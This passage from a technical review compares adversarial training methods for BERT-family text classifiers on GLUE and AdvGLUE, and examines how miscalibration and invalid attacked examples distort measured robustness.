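| QQP | 60.4 | 67.5 | +7.1 |
| MNLI | 58.4 | 56.7 | −1.7 |
| QNLI | 57.9 | 61.8 | +3.9 |
| RTE | 78.9 | 72.0 | −6.9 |

The average rose from 59.1 to 61.1, the highest on the AdvGLUE leaderboard in March 2022. For this average, Wu and colleagues gave each of QQP's two scores and each of MNLI's two parts the same weight as any other task. With Wang and colleagues' method, the gain is slightly smaller, from 60.9 to 62.5.

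CreAT raised accuracy on SST-2 and QNLI from just below the majority-class rate to a few points above it. Accuracy on QQP stayed below that rate, and accuracy on both entailment tasks fell. SMART had nearly the opposite effect on RoBERTa, with a large gain on RTE and a loss on SST-2, so these methods don't consistently favour one type of task.

Extra pretraining may help even without an attack. To check this, Wu and colleagues pretrained a second BERT-base model for the same number of extra steps without the attack. On AdvGLUE's development set, the original model averaged 35.4 over five runs, compared with 36.4 after ordinary extra pretraining and 39.1 after CreAT pretraining. FreeLB, which is applied during fine-tuning instead, reached 37.6. Most of CreAT's gain for BERT therefore came from the attack, but Wu and colleagues reported no such control for DeBERTa. The extra pretraining also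 takes a lot of computation, about 100 hours on 16 GPUs for a large model.

HyPe adds random noise between the layers and involves no attack at all. Yuan and colleagues tested it on AdvGLUE with BERT-large, and accuracy rose on every task:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | HyPe |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.03 | 34.45 |
| QQP | 37.91 | 40.17 |
| MNLI, matched | 28.72 | 32.51 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 27.05 | 27.78 |
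| QNLI | 39.77 | 47.97 |
| RTE | 40.46 | 48.56 |

The scores for ordinary fine-tuning exactly match those of Wang and colleagues, so Yuan and colleagues probably copied them instead of training their own baseline. Part of the gain could then come from differences in set-up, or from their search over learning rates for HyPe. Every HyPe score is still below the majority-class rate. HyPe has no adversarial component, yet it improved BERT on all five tasks, while SMART improved it on none. This is more a reason to be cautious about small gains on AdvGLUE than evidence that adding noise helps.

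### GenerAT: turning gradients into words

GenerAT uses the gradient of an embedding attack to choose real replacement words. Zhao and Mao built it on DeBERTa-v3 because that model's pretraining already provides a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator becomes the classifier and shares one table of embeddings with the generator.

1. The classifier reads "I like this funny movie", and the one-step sign method gives a perturbation of the embeddings.
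2. The procedure hides a random selection of the tokens, such as "like" and "movie".
3. The generator receives the embeddings of the partly hidden sentence with the perturbation added, and predicts the missing words. Because both networks use the same embeddings, a gradient from the classifier can influence the generator's choice.
4. Words drawn from these predictions go into the sentence, which might become "I enjoy this funny film".
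5. The classifier trains on the original and the altered sentence together.

The loss in the last step has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{task}} + 1.5\,\ell_{\text{detection}} + 4\,\ell_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the original sentence. The second trains the classifier to mark each token of the altered sentence as original or replaced, much as in pretraining. The third is the symmetric KL divergence between the predictions for the two sentences. SMART also uses this divergence, but here the altered sentence is real text.

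With DeBERTa-v3-large, GenerAT averaged 80.1% on AdvGLUE's development set, compared with 66.9% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Zhao and Mao compare GenerAT mainly with methods that use BERT, the best of which averaged 45.7%, and they take the difference as a sign that perturbing embeddings works poorly for text. The stronger model accounts for about 21 of those 34 points, and GenerAT for 13. A fair comparison with embedding perturbation would require training DeBERTa-v3-large with SMART or FreeLB, which Zhao and Mao did not do.

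Model size also matters. With GenerAT, DeBERTa-v3-xsmall (71 million parameters) averaged 56.5%, ten points less than the large model (436 million parameters) averaged with ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhao and Mao's ablation removes parts of the method while keeping the large backbone:

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 79.0 | 66.9 |
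| Attack and consistency, no detection | 62.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 83.9 | 71.1 |
| Detection, no attack or consistency | 65.4 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| All of GenerAT | 69.6 | 89.7 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 80.1 |

Continuing the pretraining task of detecting replaced words adds 6.8 points without the adversarial attack. The attack and the consistency penalty add 4.2 points without detection, so detection appears to help more than the adversarial part alone. Using all three adds 13.2 points, 2.2 more than the two gains combined.

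The ablation can't show how much the gradient contributes, because Zhao and Mao removed the attack and the consistency penalty together. The missing control is a version of GenerAT in which the generator picks plausible words without using the gradient. If that version also reached 80%, the method's success would come from training on varied real text, not from the adversarial direction.

The development set is small, and GenerAT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on RTE is only eight of 81 examples. The improvement appears on all five tasks, so pure luck is unlikely, but its size is uncertain. Zhao and Mao also seem to have chosen the weights 1.5 and 4 from 40 combinations based on results on the adversarial RTE examples, and they list different learning rates for the best performance on each task. Choosing settings on the same examples used for the final score tends to inflate that score.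 They report no result for AdvGLUE's larger test set, so GenerAT's 80.1 can't be compared with CreAT's 61.1.

On clean text, GenerAT scored as follows:

| SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.3 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 89.9 | 92.4 |

Zhao and Mao conclude that GenerAT does not sacrifice clean accuracy, but they give no scores for ordinary fine-tuning in the same set-up. In He and colleagues' published results, DeBERTa-v3-large scored at least 91.8% on every task that uses accuracy. GenerAT scored about two points or more below that on QQP and RTE. On RTE, two points is only five or six examples, so the gap could be chance. QQP's development set is too large for chance to explain the gap, but differences in training could.

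The generator also does not check that a replacement preserves the label. Zhao and Mao left out this check to save computation and because the suitable threshold differed between datasets. In one of their examples, two questions about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station are changed so that one is about dying on Mars and the other about dying on the "International Flight Station". The two questions no longer mean the same thing, but the consistency penalty still trains the model to keep its original prediction. In a similar way, SAFER made BERT less likely to detect antonyms, and GenerAT could have the same side effect. AdvGLUE's automatically altered examples would not reveal it, because they all keep their original labels.

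### Training on misspellings

In Cohen and colleagues' tests of DeBERTa-v3, adversarial fine-tuning with a small embedding radius helped little with misspelled words. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 1,000 examples from BLESS, the dataset of word pairs, and then made random character errors in the test words. NEFTune, one of the comparison methods, adds random noise to the embeddings. The table gives mean accuracy.

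| Training | Clean | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| NEFTune | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Embedding attack only | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Embedding attack and character edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Training on the embedding attack alone improved accuracy on altered text by at most 0.4 points, no more than training with random noise did. Adding character edits to the training improved it by 4 to 6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text. The model still lost about 24 points when a single character was missing, compared with 29 after ordinary training.

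To choose an edit, the method first picks a type at random, such as deleting, swapping or doubling a character. It then creates every version of the sentence *x* with one such edit and selects

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\; g \cdot \big(E(z)-E(x)\big)$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss at the clean embeddings. The dot product estimates how much each edit would raise the loss, so the method does not have to run every version through the model. Part of each batch uses these edited sentences, and the rest uses the ordinary embedding attack. On a batch of 32 sentences, an update with LoRA took 116 milliseconds in ordinary training, 163 with the embedding attack and 171 with character edits as well.

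The estimate is reliable only for small changes, but Cohen and colleagues introduced the method because character edits change the embeddings a lot, so the chosen edit may be far from the worst one. Random misspellings might work just as well in training, but the BLESS experiment did not include them as a control. The experiment is also a favourable test because its edits (deletion, swapping and doubling) all occur in training. However, the model gets only two words in BLESS, and a GLUE sentence provides more context for guessing the original word.

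For changes to whole words, the embedding attack looks more successful at first. Cohen and colleagues also tested their DeBERTa-v3 models for Banking77 on altered text. Training with the attack raised accuracy by these percentage points:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | Replaced words | Deleted words | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| BitFit | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
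| Adapters | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In every row, the gain on altered text is smaller than the gain on clean text, so the model loses more points to an altered word than it did before. We would expect this if adversarial training improved the classifier in general without making it particularly resistant to changed words. The gains are below one point with full fine-tuning, which most of the DeBERTa experiments on GLUE use.

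### Training on attacked text

A more direct approach is to run a text attack in advance and train on the results. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, tried this with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on four GLUE tasks and a set of long film reviews. They kept each pretrained model fixed and trained only adapters. One adapter learned from clean text, one from attacked text, and one from both. For RoBERTa and TextFooler's word replacements, the GLUE results were:

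| | Clean text only | Attacked text only | Both | Mixed adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, clean | 90.0 | 68.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 |
| MRPC, attacked | 51.1 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| QNLI, clean | 94.8 | 49.4 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| QNLI, attacked | 56.0 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| RTE, clean | 85.2 | 52.7 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| RTE, attacked | 33.6 | 76.2 | 62.7 | 76.6 |
| SST-2, clean | 95.9 | 51.0 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
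| SST-2, attacked | 42.4 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 58.9 |

Training on both clean and attacked text raised accuracy on attacked text by 8 to 29 points and lowered accuracy on clean text by at most 3 points. The benefit was much more consistent than that of SMART or FreeLB on AdvGLUE, but the test was also easier because the same attack produced the training and test examples.

On clean text, the adapter trained only on attacked text scores about the same as a constant answer would on all four tasks, yet it does much better on the attacked versions of QNLI, RTE and SST-2. A model that had learned the task should do at least as well on the original sentences, so the adapter may have learned to recognise traces of the attack instead. For example, TextFooler makes a positive review look negative to the classifier it targets, so odd, negative-looking replacements could become a sign that the true label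 is "positive". On MRPC, even the attacked score of 68.6% is no better than always answering "equivalent".

The last column of the table is Nguyen and Le's own method, which combines the clean and attacked adapters separately for each input:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{attacked}}$$

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model and each Δ is the set of weights in one adapter. The mixing weight β depends on entropy, which is low when a prediction is confident and high when the probabilities are nearly equal. If the clean adapter's prediction is confident, β moves towards 1 and that adapter dominates. If its prediction is uncertain, the method treats the input as probably attacked and relies more on the other adapter. For RoBERTa, the mixture nearly matched the better of the two adapters on both clean and attacked text.

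This method has a weakness, because an attack can make a model confidently wrong, and β would then give more weight to the adapter that the attack had fooled. An attacker who could query the mixed model might search for such inputs, but Nguyen and Le describe testing on attacked datasets generated beforehand.

They also tested whether protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the average gain in accuracy on attacked text from training on both clean and attacked text instead of clean text alone. Each average covers the five datasets and all the attacks of one kind.

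| Attacks in training | Attacks in testing | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | Word changes | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Word changes | Character changes | +3.4 | +8.8 |

Training on character changes gave some protection against word changes, and vice versa. Nguyen and Le conclude that training on character changes transfers better, but in these figures that holds for RoBERTa and not for BERT. Mixed adapters gave larger gains, about 12 points in three of the four cases and 6 points for RoBERTa trained on word changes.

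As the number of word-level attacks used in training grew from one to three, ordinary training on clean and altered text raised RoBERTa's accuracy against unfamiliar attacks from 60.4% to 64.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.9% to 86.1%. The mixed adapters improved from 65.7% to 69.1% against unfamiliar attacks and stayed at 91.6% on clean text. They need extra computation for every input because the method must run each adapter before setting the mixing weights. Nguyen and Le did not test DeBERTa, which may have less to gain because it starts with higher accuracy on altered text.

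## How much of the measured robustness is real?

Measured robustness is too high when an attack misses damaging changes that exist, and too low when the attack changes a text's correct label, so that a reasonable answer counts as a mistake. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the first error can triple DeBERTa-base's apparent accuracy under attack. The size of the second error depends heavily on the attack. In the largest human study described below, people disagreed with the original label on about one in seven texts from one attack and almost half of those from another.

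### How overconfidence hides weaknesses

A search-based text attack tries edits to the input and builds on those that most lower the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability hardly changes, the search has no basis for choosing between edits and can miss a combination that would fool the classifier.

Confidence can change without any change in the model's answers. The classifier produces a score *l* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

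$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model chooses the same label at any temperature. A low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a high one makes them nearly equal.

Suppose the right label's score is 4 points above the wrong one's, and an edit cuts the lead to 2. At a temperature of 1, the right label's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so the attacker can see that the edit is useful. At a temperature of 0.1, both probabilities round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attacker can't tell that the edit has brought the model just as close to a mistake.

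Raina and colleagues checked this explanation by lowering the temperature of a trained model. TextFooler starts by ranking the words in a sentence by importance, and the rankings before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. With two labels, temperature alone can't change which edit lowers the predicted label's probability more, so rounding is probably the main cause of the difference.

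Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Some training methods use gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient for the weights to a length of 1 before every update. A batch that the model already classifies well normally produces a small gradient, but after normalisation it counts as much as any other batch. Training therefore probably keeps pushing the model's scores apart long after its predictions are correct. Normalisation raised DeBERTa's average confidence on clean film reviews from 97.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 99.96%. Gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, had no such effect.

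An attacker can undo the overconfidence by recalibrating the model. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that best fit the labels of validation examples, attacked the rescaled model, and then tested the resulting texts on the original. Since the two models always predict the same label, a text that fools one also fools the other.

The table gives accuracy, averaged over three seeds, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews that is not part of GLUE. The PWWS attack replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary.

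| Training of DeBERTa-base | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | PWWS | PWWS, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary, low temperature set afterwards | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary, gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
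| PGD, gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |

PGD training with gradient normalisation appears to raise accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 58.0%, but accuracy falls back to 17.7% after recalibration. The fourth row is the clearest example of measured robustness that is not real, because changing the temperature of a trained model tripled its apparent robustness without changing any of its answers.

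PGD and FreeLB training without normalisation did not create an illusion of robustness. Their gains of about 2 points against TextFooler remained after recalibration, and their gains against PWWS were larger, at 6 points for PGD and 4 for FreeLB. The benefit of PGD training varies by dataset. Without recalibration, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9% on AG News, a dataset of news articles labelled by topic, but lowered it from 5.8% to 4.9% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

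Ranking methods by apparent robustness can put them in the wrong order. DDi-AT, a variant of PGD training that normalises gradients, scored 61.1% under PWWS when its training attack took three steps and 40.1% when it took seven. After recalibration, the three-step version fell to 23.1% and the seven-step version to 31.2%, so the stronger training attack gave more real protection.

Testing a model on texts that fooled another model can still overstate its robustness. The three-step DDi-AT model had 52.5% accuracy on TextFooler examples built against the ordinary model, compared with 18.4% when the attack targeted the recalibrated DDi-AT model directly. AdvGLUE also reuses examples built against other models, so it can overstate robustness too.

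Extreme underconfidence is harder to correct. At a very high temperature, the model gave its chosen label a probability of 50.00007%, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 21.0%. Ordinary recalibration didn't lower that accuracy. Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which brought accuracy back down to 17.8%.

### A smaller gain that survives

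Raina and colleagues also tried training at a high temperature. They divided the model's scores by 200, which makes the probabilities nearly equal, so training has to push the scores much further apart to reduce the loss. The temperature returns to normal after training, and an attack then has to overcome a larger gap between the scores.

On Rotten Tomatoes, training at a high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration, with both models using gradient normalisation. Clean accuracy fell by one point. Without recalibration, the high-temperature model scored 56.6% under attack, so most of its apparent gain was also illusory.

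Few results exist for DeBERTa-base under search-based text attacks on GLUE tasks, but the same experiments provide some. The table compares normal training with training at the temperature that worked best against TextFooler on each task. All scores, including those for CoLA, are accuracy after recalibration. BAE replaces words with ones that BERT predicts from context, and DeepWordBug misspells words.

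| Task | Training temperature | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1 | 83.7 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| CoLA | 10 | 84.2 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| QNLI | 1 | 93.2 | 35.7 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| QNLI | 50 | 93.0 | 36.7 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| MRPC | 1 | 87.5 | 46.4 | 38.8 | 28.6 | 33.5 |
| MRPC | 10 | 88.2 | 48.7 | 43.9 | 32.8 | 35.0 |

Every score under attack improves, but by at most about 5 points. On MRPC, the TextFooler scores have standard deviations of 3.9 and 5.6 points over three seeds, so the gain on that task could easily be noise. A temperature of 50 lowered MRPC accuracy under TextFooler to 31.9%. The score at the best temperature for each task is also slightly inflated, because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

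The gain on CoLA under TextFooler is large relative to its variation between seeds, but hard to interpret because the attack can change whether a sentence is acceptable.

High-temperature training may work best with little data. On the full AG News training set of 96,000 articles, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 29.5% to 23.5%. With 10,000 articles, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. QNLI, the largest of the three GLUE tasks tested, also gained the least under TextFooler.

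TextFooler and an embedding attack rank the tasks differently. Under the embedding attack in Altinisik and colleagues' test, the ordinary model scored 40.1% on QNLI and 12.0% on MRPC. Under TextFooler, the scores are 20.7% on QNLI and 38.8% on MRPC. One possible reason is that replacing words can easily make two paraphrases differ in meaning but can rarely turn different sentences into paraphrases. If so, some MRPC attacks succeed because the two sentences no longer mean the same thing.

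### What did AdvGLUE's filters remove?

Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the adversarial examples they generated either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators, a higher figure than their own breakdown supports. The table shows why they discarded examples, with figures averaged over the five word-level attacks. The first five columns are shares of all successful attacks. The last column, calculated from the other five, is the share of the examples annotators saw that they rejected.

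| Task | Failed to fool the other models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Kept | Rejected by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 68 |

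Automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples before any annotator saw them. A transfer filter removes examples that fail to fool other models, but that failure doesn't show whether the label is still right. For example, a harmless synonym that fools BERT but not RoBERTa is a valid attack on BERT. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that TextFooler did best overall with human judges, but its examples transferred worst to other models. A transfer filter can therefore discard good examples.

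AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words is a poor test of whether an edited example keeps its original label, because changing one word can reverse the label, while replacing several with synonyms can leave it unchanged.

Annotators saw only about a fifth of the examples and rejected 53% to 71% of those. The share of invalid examples in the full set may be lower, because an edit that really changes the label should fool all three models and therefore pass the transfer filter easily. The rejected examples make up 10% to 14% of the full set, but that isn't the overall rate of invalid examples, since annotators didn't check the rest.

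Annotators can disagree about an example even when no attack has altered it. Wang and colleagues had their trained annotators label 100 unaltered examples per task, and the majority vote matched the official MNLI label on only 85. About 15% of unaltered MNLI examples, if not more, would therefore fail AdvGLUE's human check. On QNLI, however, agreement between annotators fell from 0.68 on unaltered examples to 0.11 on attacked ones (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which suggests that many attacked pairs had no clear answer.

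The pass rate also depends on the kind of edit. On MNLI, 65% of the misspelled examples that reached annotators passed, compared with 22% of TextFooler's word replacements.

### Do people still choose the original label?

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged reviews that nine word-level attacks had altered. They gave 71.9% of the altered texts the original label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. The number of changed words made no measurable difference, which is further reason to doubt that AdvGLUE's 15% limit does much to keep labels valid.

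Their results help estimate how much of DeBERTa's measured weakness comes from changed labels. They used three sets of reviews, including Rotten Tomatoes, where ordinary DeBERTa's clean accuracy is 89.0%. The last column of the table gives a generous correction, which assumes that the same share of successful attacks on DeBERTa was invalid and counts the model as right on all the invalid ones.

| Attack | People choose the original label | DeBERTa's accuracy under attack | Corrected accuracy |
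|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 17.8 | 28 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 31.4 | 57 |

Under TextFooler, DeBERTa remains very vulnerable even after the correction. Under BAE, almost half of the measured loss could come from changed labels. The correction probably goes too far, because people also disagree with the official label on 11% of unaltered reviews. An attacker who had to preserve the label might also find another edit that works. The figures are only a guide, because the people judged attacks on DistilBERT, not DeBERTa.

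Evidence on GLUE tasks is thinner. *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduced an attack that lengthens sentences, reports that human accuracy dropped to 71.5% on QQP pairs altered by TextFooler. One replacement changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers gave the original label to 84% of MNLI examples from the paper's own attack, compared with the 70% that Li and colleagues measured for BERT-ATTACK.

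These rates aren't directly comparable. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that, on financial news, its own attack preserved the label in 59% of cases and a rival attack in 50%. The paper points out that such rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the judges and the dataset, and that no standard procedure exists. Some failures are obvious under any procedure. In one negative review from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

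A much harsher figure comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT are invalid, but they require every replacement to preserve the meaning. People judged individual replacements, and only 24% of TextFooler's passed when they saw the surrounding words. If replacements are independent, the chance that an attack with *i* of them is valid is

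$$p^{\,i}, \qquad \text{for example } 0.24^3 \approx 0.014$$

The result therefore depends on the number of replacements. A change in meaning also does not always change the label. Replacing "dull" with "slow" changes what a review says about a film but leaves it negative. Attacked accuracy is scored against the label, so 96% to 99% is not an estimate of how often the benchmark marks a correct answer wrong.

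Human ratings of similarity also depend on how the texts are shown. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, judges compared whole sentences and gave average similarity scores of 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for the entailment dataset SNLI, where 1 means "similar". Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed word and got a far less favourable result for the same attack. They argue that people comparing long texts may overlook small changes.

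Stricter rules for replacements can remove much of the apparent vulnerability. TextFooler requires a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement. When Hauser and colleagues added this rule to PWWS and BERT-ATTACK, PWWS's success rate on AG News fell from 65% to 16% and BERT-ATTACK's fell from 79% to 21%. TextFooler still succeeded 85% of the time, so the rule doesn't make BERT robust.

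Training on invalid adversarial examples can also harm a model. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar, and people judged that the resulting examples preserved meaning better. The model's accuracy fell after training on the original attack's examples, but not after training on the stricter version's.

### What should a credible evaluation on GLUE include?

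A robustness test needs a stronger attack than the one used in training, with more steps, several random starts and ideally a different search method. For example, the A3T image classifier from Altinisik and colleagues scored 68.0% against a one-step attack, but 54.6% against 20 steps of PGD and 52.1% against AutoAttack.

Testing at several radii would show where the model's robustness ends and whether the attack works. Accuracy should keep falling as the radius grows. If it levels off well above the majority-class rate, the attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples. If it levels off at that rate, the model may be giving the same answer for every input, as the PGD-trained DeBERTa seems to do on the largest tasks.

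Models should be recalibrated before any attack that relies on their probabilities or the gradients of those probabilities. Embedding attacks have the same weakness as word searches, since the gradient of the loss vanishes when the model gives the right label a probability of almost exactly 1. Raina and colleagues found that fitting a single temperature was more reliable than Platt scaling, a more flexible method that sometimes made models look even more robust.

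Results should also cover several seeds, particularly on MRPC and RTE, and for text attacks, people should check the labels of the altered texts. The table compares three of the main DeBERTa studies.

| Check | Altinisik and colleagues | Raina and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack than in training | No, the same three-step PGD | Partly: four text attacks, mostly unlike the training attack | Not applicable: ordinary fine-tuning |
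| Several radii or limits | No, only 0.01 | No, default settings | No, one fixed set |
| Recalibration | Not reported | Yes | Not applicable: no search against DeBERTa |
| Several seeds | Not reported for GLUE | Three | One score per model |
| Majority-class rate | Not reported | Not reported | Label counts only |
| Human-checked labels | Not needed: text unchanged | No | Yes, for most automatic attacks |

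None of the three passes every check that applies to it. The AdvGLUE scores for GenerAT and CreAT benefit from the same human-checked labels, but they too come from fixed examples rather than a search for inputs that fool the finished model.

Closing several of these gaps would take little compute. Testing the A3T models with more steps, other radii and a recalibrated output, and counting how often each label appears under attack, would require no new training. Additional seeds would require training, but each run on RTE and MRPC, where more seeds matter most, takes only a few hundred updates per stage.
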